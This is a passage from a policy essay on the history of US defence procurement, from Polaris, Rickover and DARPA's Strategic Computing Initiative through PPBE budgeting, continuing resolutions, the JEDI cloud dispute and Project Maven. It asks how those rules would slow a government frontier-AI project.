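(optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) ÷ 6

A task that might take 4, 6 or 14 weeks therefore counted as 7. A computer added up the times along every route through the network and found the longest, since a delay there would delay the whole missile. Managers could then concentrate on the tasks along that route. Government agencies and companies adopted the method widely.

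The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky concluded that PERT had done little to build Polaris. Hewlett and Duncan, drawing on his work, report that Raborn's own staff and contractors never accepted it as a useful tool but put up with it because it helped Raborn sell and defend the programme. The summary of Sapolsky's book in the MIT Security Studies Program's *The Polaris System Development* calls PERT "as much a device to protect the program from external interference" as a way to manage it. Laufer and Jeffrey (2014) quote his verdict on the whole management system, that it "mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed", as long as people believed in it for long enough.

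The protection probably worked because a budget official who doubted a schedule would be given a computer's forecast for thousands of tasks, which he could not check. He would also look foolish demanding a new layer of control over an office that everyone considered the best-run in government. Sapolsky identified three other strategies. Polaris's supporters persuaded people that it did something no rival weapon could, drew possible opponents into the programme, and gave up some short-term gains to keep long-term support.

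Rickover regarded PERT as a sham. He avoided management systems altogether and relied on reports sent directly to him. "Assign complete responsibility for a project to a man, not to an organization," he told Congress. Unlike Raborn, he had mastered the engineering, and he threatened contractors, whereas Raborn befriended them. Both men delivered their projects, so the two cases give conflicting evidence about what kind of person should lead an AI project.

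### Which programmes people remember

Sapolsky set out to explain a government programme that had worked, and *DARJ Reading List* (2011), a set of reviews for Pentagon purchasing staff, calls his book a "success study". *Nuclear Navy* was also written because its subject, Rickover, had succeeded. He suggested the book himself to the commission's historians in 1962, and they agreed partly because they wondered whether he had a "magic formula" that others could use. They insisted on full access and kept control of their conclusions.

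The famous cases are all single-leader programmes that succeeded, which creates a selection problem. To find out whether having one leader helps, a researcher would also need to count the single-leader programmes that failed, and the successes and failures among programmes that several offices ran together. Nobody seems to have made the full count.

Some military programmes succeeded without one leader throughout. Two Air Force commands jointly staffed the project office for the B-52 bomber. One command led during development and the other during production. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first B-52 delivered arrived with all its equipment in working order. The bomber is still flying, but hardly anyone cites its management as a model for AI.

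### The nuclear aeroplane

The clearest failure under one leader was an attempt to power a bomber with a reactor, so that it could stay in the air without refuelling. The Air Force began paying for studies in 1946. From late 1952 one of its officers, Donald Keirn, headed both the Air Force's office for the project and the aircraft reactors branch of the Atomic Energy Commission. This was nearly the same arrangement as Rickover's, in the same division of the commission. Keirn had already led the Air Force's office for its first American turbojet engine, according to Waid's *History in Two*.

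When the Kennedy administration cancelled the project in March 1961, it had cost about $1.04 billion. No aeroplane had flown on nuclear power, and nobody had built a prototype. By comparison, the figures in *Nuclear Navy* for research and land-based prototypes in Rickover's programme up to 1963 add up to about $1.2 billion, excluding a civilian power station that he also built.

Congress's auditors at the GAO later reviewed the aeroplane's records and counted eight successive aims between April 1952 and March 1961. The project began as a plan for a demonstration flight, then became research, a bomber, research with no flight planned (for about two months), an experimental aircraft, a missile carrier and finally research again. The commission built an $8 million test facility in Idaho that staff used only for storage. It once waited more than two years for a policy decision it had requested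 from the Pentagon.

Although Keirn held posts in both agencies, their budgets and contracts remained separate. Each agency signed its own agreements with the engine developers, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, and the Air Force paid them fees at about twice the commission's rate. The companies were working on different designs, and the project spent roughly $563 million on General Electric's and $280 million on Pratt & Whitney's. Groves had also paid for rival methods, but he forced choices within months, whereas this project was still pursuing both designs when it ended.

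Aviation Week (1963) interpreted the audit to mean that continual reviews and changes of direction had doomed the project. The Air Force replied that it had been right to change the goal as estimates of the technology and the need for it changed. The auditors considered whether the project had a stable aim, but did not try to settle whether the changes were right or whether the project should have existed.

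The Air Force's argument had merit. A nuclear aeroplane has to lift the shielding that protects its crew from the reactor, whereas a submarine can carry far more weight. Diesel submarines also have to come near the surface for air, and a reactor removed that limit more completely than any other engine the Navy was considering. The nuclear bomber's advantage shrank as ordinary aircraft improved and ballistic missiles arrived, so Schriever's success with missiles helped to make Keirn's project unnecessary. In July 1959 the Pentagon's research chief, Herbert York, told colleagues that the project was still at least four years from an engine that could "just barely fly".

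Keirn can fairly be said never to have been a true single leader, since other people kept changing his goal, but Rickover's formal position was no stronger at the start. Rickover gained control of his goal partly by producing a working submarine nearly on schedule, after which most of the commissioners trusted him and Congress defended him. If only leaders who win that control count as single leaders, the model will always look successful.

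The two projects differed mostly in the problem each man faced. Rickover's customer wanted the same thing for years, engineers could build it, and nothing else did the job as well. An AI project would have a customer for its models, but rival companies would keep offering alternatives, and the proposals differ on exactly what the leader should build.

### Strategic Computing

The Pentagon has also tried to develop machine intelligence on a large scale before. From 1983 to 1993, its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research at companies and universities, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative at a cost of about $1 billion. American officials were alarmed by a Japanese programme to build "fifth generation" computers, and some saw it as a challenge like Sputnik, the first satellite.

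The planners of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative promised a machine that would run ten billion instructions per second and use that speed to see, hear, speak and think like a person. They planned to manage the work somewhat like the Apollo programme. Separate teams would develop chips, computer designs and AI software, and DARPA would combine the results into complete systems for the armed forces, including a self-driving vehicle.

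DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative did not have a single leader like Rickover. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, set its early direction, and Clint Kelly managed it for three years. By 1985 the office had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. Kahn left DARPA that year. Each institution had its own research to pursue, and insiders later blamed the disappointing results on poor integration, organisation and communication between the teams.

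By the time Jack Schwartz took over the computing office in 1987, it was clear that the machine the planners had described would not be built. Schwartz wanted DARPA to "surf", meaning to pick technologies that were already rising, and he cut AI funding drastically because he did not think AI was one of them. He could do this without persuading a series of committees because a DARPA office director has a good deal of personal discretion over research money. That discretion lets a director start an ambitious programme quickly, but it also lets a successor end it just as quickly. Work on computing hardware continued, and in the 1990s supercomputing programmes that did not aim for human-like intelligence replaced the initiative.

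The programme did produce useful technology. Its self-driving vehicle and related work at Carnegie Mellon University laid much of the groundwork for later driverless cars. A planning tool called DART helped the military schedule the movement of troops and supplies around the 1991 Gulf War. According to a widely repeated estimate, by 1995 DART had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI research in the previous thirty years.

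The planners underestimated how much computing power their main goal required. An ordinary phone now runs more than ten billion instructions per second, and training the models that can hold a conversation took vastly more computing power than that. A stronger leader could have made the teams work together better, but they would still have been working towards a machine that was far too small.

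## 1961 to 2024: how the procurement system grew, and why it resists exceptions

Schriever's missile office escaped most of its reviews in 1955, when there were far fewer than a new office would face today. Most of the rules a military AI project would face date from 1961 or later. Officials and legislators usually added a layer of rules after something went wrong, and rarely removed one. In July 2026 the average major weapon programme took more than 12 years to deliver anything, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures reported by Breaking Defense (2026).

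### McNamara's budget, 1961

In the 1950s each service drew up its own budget. Polaris submarines and Air Force missiles were both meant to deter the Soviet Union, but their costs were in separate budgets, and the defence secretary had no regular way to compare them. Robert McNamara, who came to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company in January 1961, brought a budgeting method with him. His staff grouped spending by purpose, such as strategic nuclear forces, set out the alternatives, and estimated what each would cost over several years. The congressional Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which reviewed the present system, calls McNamara's version a success that other federal agencies copied.

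In the 1970s a later secretary, Melvin Laird, decided that the system gave the secretary's office too much control, so he let the services propose their own programmes within a spending limit and kept the right to alter them. It still works roughly this way. In 2003 Donald Rumsfeld put more emphasis on the stage when the money is spent, and the system got its present name, Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE).

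### The reforms of 1986

In April 1980 an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran ended with eight deaths in the desert. The services involved had hardly trained together. A few years later newspapers reported that the Pentagon was paying hundreds of dollars for a hammer. (Senator Roger Wicker, who in 2024 proposed scrapping much of the purchasing rulebook, says the hammer's price was partly an accounting effect, because accountants had spread overhead costs across every item on the bill.)

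Congress responded to the military failures with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the commanders who fight wars, at the expense of the service chiefs. The act also put weapons purchasing in each service under a civilian. A presidential commission led by the industrialist David Packard addressed the purchasing scandals and recommended having fewer people between a programme manager and the top. On its advice, Congress created an under secretary for acquisition, and the services grouped related programmes under executives who reported to one civilian purchasing chief.

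These reforms shortened the purchasing chain but reinforced a division of authority that makes it hard to create a single leader like Groves, who controlled requirements, contracts and money from one office. Uniformed officers decide what a service needs, civilians run the purchasing, and analysts and comptrollers decide what the service can afford. Only the defence secretary and the deputy secretary have authority over all three groups.

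The services also wrote their requirements separately, so they bought overlapping weapons and radios that could not communicate with each other. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon assigned a council of senior officers from every service to review major requirements, and Congress wrote the council into law in 1996. In 2003 the Pentagon built a formal process around the council. A service had to identify a gap in what the military could do, then show that neither existing equipment nor a change in tactics would fill it, and the other services could comment along the way. This process suits a radio better than a general-purpose AI model, which fills hundreds of small gaps and may fill others that nobody has thought of. The Pentagon began dismantling the process in August 2025.

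### Contracts and protests

Wicker writes that the armed services' purchasing regulation was eight pages long in 1948, with about a hundred more pages of guidance. The federal regulation, with its supplements, clauses and forms, now runs to some 6,000 pages. Part of the growth came from Congress's efforts to get a fair price. In 1962 it began requiring companies to submit cost data for large contracts that had no competition. In 1984 it passed the Competition in Contracting Act, which made open competition the normal way to buy.

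Losing companies had been complaining to GAO since the 1920s, but under the 1984 law a prompt complaint automatically halts work on the contract. GAO usually rules within 100 days. A company can also go to the Court of Federal Claims, where a case can last much longer.

Congress allowed exceptions to both rules. An agency can skip competition for any of seven reasons, including urgency, national security and the existence of only one capable supplier. A senior purchasing official can let work continue during a GAO protest if the need is urgent enough. Protests are also rare. RAND researchers found in 2018 that companies contested fewer than 0.3% of Pentagon contracts. Still, Wicker says officials fear that one missed requirement could halt a purchase. Contracting staff therefore write thousands of ordinary contracts as though somebody will sue over each one, which probably takes more time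 than the protests do.

The Pentagon can also use an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that Congress exempted from most federal purchasing rules, mainly to help the Pentagon get prototypes from companies that do not normally sell to it. GAO hears few protests about these agreements, but Oracle brought one after the Pentagon used an agreement in 2018 to give a small cloud company, REAN Cloud, a follow-on deal worth up to $950 million. GAO ruled that the Pentagon had exceeded its authority.

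### Clearances and permission to run software

The clearance system took its modern shape in the late 1940s and 1950s, after the discovery of Soviet spies such as Klaus Fuchs. After weeks of hearings in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance that Groves had ordered for Oppenheimer, largely because of associations Groves had known about. Background investigators now check each applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past, and in 2024 a top-secret clearance commonly took around eight months. Non-citizens can rarely get one, which matters to AI companies because they recruit worldwide.

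Software needs separate approval before it can run on a military network. In a 1997 exercise, National Security Agency hackers broke into Pentagon networks using tools that anyone could download. Later that year the Pentagon introduced a standard procedure for approving computer systems, which it replaced with a more elaborate one in 2014. The software's owner has to classify the information it will handle, choose and install security controls, and have assessors test them. A named official then signs an authority to operate, personally accepting the remaining risk. The official in charge of another network can accept that authorisation or ask for the work to be repeated.

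This was awkward for ordinary software and is worse for frontier AI. Companies replace their models so often that a test report on one version may barely apply to the one in use. A model that writes and runs its own code is also harder to describe on a form than a payroll system is.

### How a request becomes money

PPBE is the part of the system that sets the pace. An idea goes through it in this order:

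1. Planning. The under secretary for policy's staff turn the national defence strategy into guidance for the year. By law the guidance should come out in February, but it is often late, and the Commission on PPBE Reform found that such documents were frequently the product of consensus and sometimes gave no clear direction.

2. Programming. Each service and agency spends at least a year writing a five-year plan for its people, equipment and forces, all within a fixed total. An analysis office under the defence secretary then reviews the plans. If it adds money in one place, it has to take the same amount from another.

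3. Budgeting. The comptroller checks prices and legality, and the White House budget office gives its own instructions. The president is supposed to send the budget to Congress on the first Monday in February. Committees in both houses hold hearings, rewrite it and pass the laws that provide the money.

4. Execution. The financial year starts on 1 October, and officials can sign contracts once the money reaches them.

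Several cycles run at once. In the Commission on PPBE Reform's example, staff writing the programme for 2027 may also be planning 2028, finishing the 2026 budget, defending the 2025 one in Congress and spending the money for 2024. The commission says an issue often takes two years to get through the process, and sometimes four or more. A few issues move faster if senior leaders want them badly enough and everyone agrees on the change.

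Congress votes money in narrow budget lines. The Pentagon's research request had 668 lines in 1980 and 934 in 2022, and thousands of pages of supporting books describe what each line is for. Officials have to stick to those descriptions. A programme of record, meaning one with its own approved line in the long-term budget, has an advantage every year because its managers only have to ask for more of the same. A former senior official compared the budget with a castle that has no doors. The big contractors are already inside, and the Pentagon's innovation offices have opened some ways in for newcomers, but these give only limited access.

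Moving money between budget lines during the year, known as reprogramming, is possible but slow. Small transfers do not need Congress's approval, but they still take six weeks to two months on average to get through the Pentagon's own offices, and longer if nobody can find a programme to take the money from. Larger ones go through several levels of the Pentagon, the White House budget office and every committee with a claim on the programme. Even the manager of a programme worth billions needs permission to move money between its own accounts. In 10 of the 11 years from 2011 to 2021, the Pentagon did not use all the transfer authority Congress had given it, so Congress is not always the obstacle.

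Very large exceptions do happen. The commission counted 194 new programmes that the Pentagon asked to start in mid-year between 2015 and 2022. Nearly three quarters had a total cost below $50 million, but one exceeded $14.7 billion. A large AI project could try the same route if the committees wanted it.

### The colour of money

Congress also divides defence money into categories, known as colours, that officials cannot freely mix. A law dating from 1809 requires officials to spend each appropriation only on its stated purpose. Research money normally lasts two years, purchase money three, construction money five, and operations money one.

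A computing cluster needs nearly every colour of money. The building counts as construction, the chips as procurement and the training of a new model as research, while electricity, repairs and rented cloud capacity usually count as operations. If chips cost less than expected and electricity costs more, the project's leader cannot simply spend the leftover chip money on electricity.

Software fits the colours of money especially badly because developers never finish it. The Commission on PPBE Reform describes a 2023 patch to DEAMS, an Air Force accounting system. Financial managers and lawyers spent considerable time deciding which parts improved the system, which required research money, and which only maintained it, which required operations money, although the programmers saw no such difference. The Air Force had to move money between accounts before it could pay for the whole patch.

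In another of the commission's cases, the agency that searches for missing servicemen had told Congress it would build a database of their files and had asked only for operations money. When it decided to buy ready-made software instead, officials concluded that it needed procurement money. The agency had to wait for that decision, then for the Pentagon to send Congress a request for $9.1 million, and then months more for the committees to agree.

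An AI model would keep raising the DEAMS question, because engineers continue training a model after its release, partly on what users do with it, so maintaining it and improving it are the same work. As an experiment, Congress has let a small group of software programmes pay for everything from one account. The commission preferred the simpler change of letting any existing colour of money cover software from its first version to its last update.

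Officials who spend the wrong colour of money can break the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids them to commit money they do not legally have. The commission found 13 reported violations between 2011 and 2022 in which officials had used operations money for software and related systems. A deliberate violation is a crime, although nobody appears ever to have been convicted of one.

### Continuing resolutions

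If Congress has not passed a budget by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that lets departments keep spending at about last year's rate. The Pentagon has operated under one in all but 12 of the last 49 financial years, according to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026), and in 9 of the last 10, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Impact of Continuing Resolutions on DoD Acquisition Programs* (2025).

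A continuing resolution, which provides temporary funding, normally bars the Pentagon from raising production or starting anything that had no money the year before. GAO calculates that the Pentagon spent an average of about 123 days a year under these resolutions from 2011 to 2025. A new programme has nothing to spend during that time, while existing ones can get by on the previous year's money.

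Managers of 36 of the 74 programmes GAO surveyed reported schedule delays. Staff at a base in San Antonio had expected to pay $579,000 for a maintenance contract, but the price had risen to $1,445,000 by the time they had the money. Financial staff on the F-35 fighter estimated that they spent a fifth of their time adjusting the budget to these rules. GAO did not choose the 74 programmes to be representative, so the share for the whole Pentagon could be higher or lower. It also says the available data rarely allow a precise measure of the harm.

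Operations money expires on 30 September even if the full budget arrives months late, so an office that rents computing power may have only a few months to commit a year's worth of money. Contracting offices then have to handle a year's work in a rush.

Congress has allowed one general exception. Since the 2024 defence authorisation act, the services can start new research and purchase programmes during a continuing resolution, up to $100 million a year, if the defence secretary approves. That is a thousandth of Chessen and Martell's $100 billion a year for a modern Manhattan Project. Congress can also add a clause to the resolution for a particular programme, and a project the president backed would probably get one.

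### Twenty months for a computing cluster

Suppose a Pentagon AI office decides in June 2027 that it needs a new computing cluster. June is about the latest it could ask, because the budget estimates go to the comptroller in late summer. A request made in the autumn would probably have to wait for the following year's cycle.

| Date | What happens | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | The office gets the cluster into its agency's plan | 0 |
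| February 2028 | The president sends the budget for financial year 2029 to Congress | 8 |
| October 2028 | The financial year starts under a continuing resolution, so the office cannot begin | 16 |
| February 2029 | Congress passes the full budget after a delay of average length | 20 |

The companies that build frontier models do not wait. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits, found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the world's largest one had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Over twenty months that gives

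2^(20/7) ≈ 7.2

so the largest data centre would be about seven times bigger when the money arrived than when the office asked for it. If the office had asked for a cluster a tenth the size of the largest and then built exactly that, it would own one with little more than 1% of the largest one's capacity.

The figure of seven is rough. Epoch AI had only ten past records, and when Cottier varied the data to allow for errors, most of the resulting growth rates lay between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Over twenty months, that is growth of between four and fifteen times. The records also come in jumps. Epoch AI expected no data centre to be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has the computing power of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, until the second half of 2027, and then expected a Meta site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million around January 2028. On that forecast, the computing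 power of the largest data centre would more than triple in the first seven months of the office's wait.

The office could limit the damage by asking for a sum of money instead of a particular machine, since newer chips do more work per dollar. But the budget books have to describe what the money is for, and committees distrust vague descriptions. The office could also rent capacity from a cloud company, which is quicker but makes it depend on the same companies as everyone else.

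The twenty months cover only the wait for money. The office would then have to sign a contract, which took nearly two years for purchases between $10 million and $100 million, according to a 2017 GAO finding that Wicker cites. Construction would follow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to a working site at under two years for the largest projects, about as long as the Pentagon can take to sign a contract for a much smaller purchase.

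### What the law forbids and what officials avoid

Part of the procurement system is law, and a defence secretary who ignored that part would end up in court or in front of a congressional committee. Much of the rest is practice that the Pentagon chose and could change, though critics tend to treat all of it as law.

| Obstacle | Set by law | Within the Pentagon's power |
|---|---|---|
| New money | Congress has to vote it | How long services take to prepare a request |
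| Colour of money | Officials can spend money only on its stated purpose | How cautiously lawyers classify software |
| Continuing resolutions | No new programmes, with small exceptions | Asking Congress for a special clause |
| Competition | Required unless one of seven exceptions applies | How readily officials use the exceptions |
| GAO protests | Work normally stops while GAO decides | Overriding the stop when the need is urgent |
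| Requirements | A joint council has to exist | How much paperwork the council wants |
| Network approval | Agencies have to protect their systems | How many offices repeat the same tests |

The law accounts for most of the twenty months in the example, because Congress works to a yearly calendar. The Pentagon controls most of what comes before and after. A leader with a letter from the defence secretary could therefore formally remove many of the obstacles in the right-hand column in a morning, but whether people would then behave differently depends on what they stand to lose.

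### Why people in the system resist

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that government managers pay more attention to the constraints on their work than to its goals. Outsiders can easily see whether an agency broke a hiring rule or awarded a contract without competition, but they find it much harder to see whether it has made the country safer. So managers learn to avoid breaking rules, even when failing to meet the agency's goals would do more harm.

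Contracting officers are more exposed to blame for breaking a rule than for delay. If an officer awards a contract without competition and an auditor objects, her signature is on the file. After a violation of the Anti-Deficiency Act, the department must send the president and Congress a report naming the official responsible. No law requires such a report when a contract takes two years, and there may be no single official to name, because a dozen people each took two months. The Commission on PPBE Reform found that officials sometimes avoided faster methods, including other transaction agreements, because their incentives rewarded caution. Some programme managers had stopped asking to move money after too many refusals.

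Some of the delay is unintentional. The commission heard that some finance and contracting staff did not know which flexible methods they were allowed to use. There are also too few of them. MeriTalk reports that GAO found workforce problems in 40 of 48 programmes, after the Pentagon approved more than 48,000 employees for a resignation scheme in the first half of 2025.

The services have stronger reasons to resist. Wilson thought that agencies are wary of joint ventures because they often care more about autonomy than about the size of their budgets. Morton Halperin, in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), wrote that each organisation has an idea of its own essence and fights hardest for the work closest to it. For the Air Force, that has meant flying combat aircraft. Because the Pentagon works within a fixed total budget, a central AI project would take money from programmes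 near a service's essence and give it to something that no service controls. The services would probably support the project's aim but assign it their least useful staff.

The history of the MRAP, a truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast of roadside bombs, supports this. Marines in Iraq urgently requested these trucks in February 2005, but the request stalled. The services did not want to spend billions on a vehicle they might not need after the war. In 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made it the Pentagon's top purchasing priority and gave it a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill them first. By the end of that year, factories were delivering more than a thousand a month. Wicker lists the MRAP among emergency programmes that show how much better purchasing works without the paperwork. The programme does show that a secretary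 can force an exception through, but doing so took two years, a war with daily casualties and large extra sums from Congress. The military later scrapped or gave away many of the trucks.

Members of Congress resist exceptions because control over spending is their main power over the military, and they punish departments that evade it. In 2019 the Pentagon transferred $1 billion to build a border wall although two House committees had refused the request. The committees' approval was customary but not legally required. Congress then lowered the thresholds for small transfers in the 2020 budget, probably partly in response, which reduced every programme manager's freedom to move money.

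Jobs in legislators' home states matter as well. The Air Force spent most of a decade trying to retire the A-10 attack aircraft, and Congress kept forbidding it. Some members admired the aircraft, and some had A-10 bases in their states. An AI project with one large site would please the legislators from one state, so its leader would come under pressure to open a second site elsewhere, even if the engineers wanted all the chips in one place.

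Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, treats government policy as the outcome of bargaining among officials whose views depend on their jobs. A comptroller who objects to an AI project may be protecting her office, but she may also be right that the project's figures make no sense. The theory predicts that she will object whether or not she is right, so it can't be used to judge her objection.

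### JEDI

Suppliers have the most direct way of stopping a project, as a cloud computing contract showed between 2019 and 2021. Under the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) plan, the Pentagon wanted a single supplier to provide one commercial cloud for the whole department, in a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. AWSInsider (2020) reports that the contracting officer found that three of the six conditions that prevent an agency from splitting such a contract applied. The Pentagon's inspector general later found the decision to use one supplier sound.

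Oracle and IBM objected before the Pentagon had chosen anyone, and Oracle lost both at GAO and in court. In October 2019 the Pentagon picked Microsoft. Amazon sued the next month, arguing that officials had misjudged the bids and that President Trump, who often attacked Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, had put pressure on them. In February 2020 a judge ordered Microsoft to stop work because she thought Amazon would probably win one of its arguments, about data storage in Microsoft's offer.

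That April, the inspector general reported that the purchase had been lawful, but that employees had broken ethics rules and the Pentagon had given Amazon some of Microsoft's confidential information, according to Federal Times (2020). The inspector general could not determine how far the White House had been involved, partly because Pentagon lawyers had told witnesses not to answer questions about it.

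The Pentagon re-evaluated the bids and chose Microsoft again in September 2020. The following January it warned Congress that it would drop the contract if the court agreed to hear the claim about Trump, because the case would then take too long, according to ETCentric's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI Contract, Reveals New Cloud Initiative*. The court refused to dismiss Amazon's case, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, and about two months later, on 6 July 2021, the Pentagon cancelled JEDI. The official explanation, quoted in UPI's *Defense Dept. cancels $10 billion JEDI cloud contract given to Microsoft* (2021), was that the contract no longer met the department's needs.

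The replacement was a contract for several suppliers. The Pentagon said at the time that only Microsoft and Amazon seemed able to meet its requirements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI, Looks to New Cloud Contract*. In December 2022 it signed with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, more than three years after it had first picked a winner. If the seven-month doubling held for that long, the largest AI data centre would grow about fortyfold.

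No court ruled that the JEDI award was unlawful. Amazon got its way because its lawsuit lasted until the contract was out of date. A single huge award gives every losing bidder a reason to sue, and a losing AI company would have even more at stake, because it could be shut out of the government's main AI project for years. Splitting the work among several companies removes much of that motive, but it also weakens the case for a single project.

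But Amazon's complaint was serious. A president with a public grudge against one bidder's founder may have influenced a $10 billion purchase, and only the lawsuit was likely to make witnesses answer questions about it under oath. Anyone who wants to exempt an AI project from bid protests would have to say who else would investigate such influence.

### What the rules protect

Many of the rules were responses to officials who had too much freedom and abused it. In 1988 the FBI revealed an investigation, called Ill Wind, into consultants who had been bribing Pentagon officials for inside information about contracts. Prosecutors charged more than 60 people and companies, and a former assistant secretary of the Navy went to prison. Congress also passed a procurement integrity law in 1988.

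Darleen Druyun's case is closer to the single-leader idea. She was the Air Force's most powerful civilian purchasing official for nearly a decade, with a reputation for getting things done. In 2004 she admitted that she had favoured Boeing in several deals while the company employed her daughter and son-in-law and was about to hire her. One was a plan to lease tanker aircraft for more than $20 billion. She had the speed and personal authority that reformers want in a leader, and her colleagues did not stop her. Senator John McCain's staff found much of the evidence by demanding Boeing's emails.

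Competition can also be worth the time it takes, and some of the best evidence comes from Wicker himself. When the Air Force made two companies compete to supply engines for the F-16 fighter, it saved up to $3 billion over twenty years and doubled the engines' reliability. Adding a second maker of Tomahawk missiles helped raise their reliability from 80% to 97%. Wicker uses these examples to argue against the current rules, which he thinks scare companies away. He has a point, since the number of companies with direct Pentagon contracts fell by a third in the 2010s while the rules on competition stayed in force.

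Independent testing has stopped bad weapons. In 1983 Congress, unhappy that the services were judging their own weapons, set up a Pentagon office to oversee realistic tests. By then the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun that had reached production quickly because it used existing parts, was already in trouble. In 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled it after tests showed that it added little to the weapons the Army already had. The Army had spent about $1.8 billion on the gun, so developing it quickly had saved nothing. A tester who reported to the gun's programme manager might have let the programme continue for years.

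The argument from democratic consent applies even to a leader who is honest and competent. Under the US Constitution, no money can leave the Treasury unless a law provides it. Groves got round the spirit of this rule with the help of seven or eight legislators, and Engel's questions show how little the rest could do. The Commission on PPBE Reform defends the slowness of PPBE partly on these grounds, because the process gives many people a hearing before a decision and produces thousands of pages of public documents, which the commission says few allied countries match. Voters and companies can find out what their military is buying, and they might have strong views about AI purchases.

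Legislators could keep their say over a new programme without making it wait twenty months. The Commission on PPBE Reform proposed letting a new programme start during a continuing resolution if the president had requested it and the spending committees in both houses had already approved it. Spending would be capped at the lower of the two committees' amounts. The AI office in the example could then begin in October 2028, provided the Senate's committee had acted by then, which it often has not. The office would have waited sixteen months instead of twenty, and the largest data centre would have grown about fivefold instead of sevenfold.

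## 2017 to 2025: central AI offices inside defence ministries

Between 2017 and 2025 the Pentagon set up three central bodies for AI, which had to work largely within the existing procurement system. Project Maven was a small team with one task, while the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), had to spread AI through the whole department. France, Israel and Britain have also set up central bodies, but none of their leaders has had powers close to Groves's.

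| | Project Maven, from 2017 | JAIC, 2018 to 2022 | CDAO, 2022 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general, with Colonel Drew Cukor running the team | Shanahan, later General Michael Groen | Craig Martell, then Radha Plumb and Doug Matty |
| Answered to | The deputy defence secretary | The chief information officer, then the deputy secretary | The deputy secretary |
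| Money | About $70 million at the start | Roughly $90 million in 2019, over $200 million a year later | Part of the Pentagon's AI request of about $1.8 billion a year |
| Staff | Six at the start | About 30 at the end of 2018, over 200 by mid-2020 | The JAIC's staff and those of three other offices |
| Contracts | The Army signed them | None of its own until 2021, then up to $75 million a year in new ones | The JAIC's power, plus the contracts of the other offices |
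| Could not control | The services' drones and programmes | The services' data, projects and budgets | The same, and the networks its tools ran on |

### Project Maven

In 2017 American drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. A team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone recorded, according to Gregory Allen (2017), who later worked at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Analysts spent much of their time counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

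Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up Maven in April 2017 to automate some of this. His memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (Department of Defense, 2017), put the under secretary for intelligence in charge of oversight and gave the services seats on a steering group. But the team reported directly to Work and updated him every month. It had to fit its software into the services' existing programmes of record in 90-day rounds.

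The six founding members were not experts in AI or even in computer science. Specialists in companies and universities had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and in which mistakes would not be disastrous. Analysing drone video met that description. According to the Department of Defense, Cukor's immediate aim was to recognise 38 classes of objects that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State.

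Project Maven needed people to label more than 150,000 images by hand to train its software. The team built its own cluster of graphics processors because the Pentagon had spent billions on cloud computing without planning for this kind of work. It gave unfinished versions to analysts who knew the Middle East and revised the software in response to their complaints. Separate offices would normally have done this work one after another, but Maven did it all at once.

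In early December 2017, just over six months after the money arrived, analysts were using the software on real drone missions. Allen called this a "frankly incredible success". He wrote within weeks of the delivery, so his account is good evidence of the project's speed and the users' enthusiasm, but weaker evidence of the software's accuracy.

Maven moved quickly without contracting authority of its own. Between September 2018 and February 2020, an Army contracting centre in Maryland awarded it four contracts and a research agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. An official from an Army laboratory managed them, and Maven's chief checked the companies' work day to day. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) concluded that this supervision was sound but that the team had not documented its methods. A new owner, or the next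 AI project, might have to work them out again. Maven produced a written guide before the evaluation came out. But in 2026 GAO found that the agencies it spoke to still did not regularly collect and share what they had learned from buying AI.

Maven's worst trouble came from a supplier, Google, which was working on the project's image recognition. After this became public in March 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which expired in 2019. C4ISRNET's *Inspector general criticizes documentation on Pentagon's artificial intelligence project* (2022) still described the episode as a high-profile controversy.

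Maven continued with other companies because many firms could do image recognition by 2018. The Anthropic dispute showed that a project to train frontier models could not change suppliers so easily. Such a project would also depend on engineers who could find another job within days.

### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, told the Pentagon that it needed a central AI organisation like the institutions that had secured its lead in nuclear weapons. In June 2018 the deputy secretary, Patrick Shanahan (no relation to the general), created the JAIC and placed it under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy.

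According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) would oversee almost all the services' AI work. In practice, the services had to coordinate with the JAIC only on AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. A service could in principle have avoided this by splitting a large project into smaller ones or by not calling it AI.

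The JAIC also did not get Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported that the centre would take over Maven, but the project stayed with the under secretary for intelligence when General Shanahan moved to the JAIC in December 2018.

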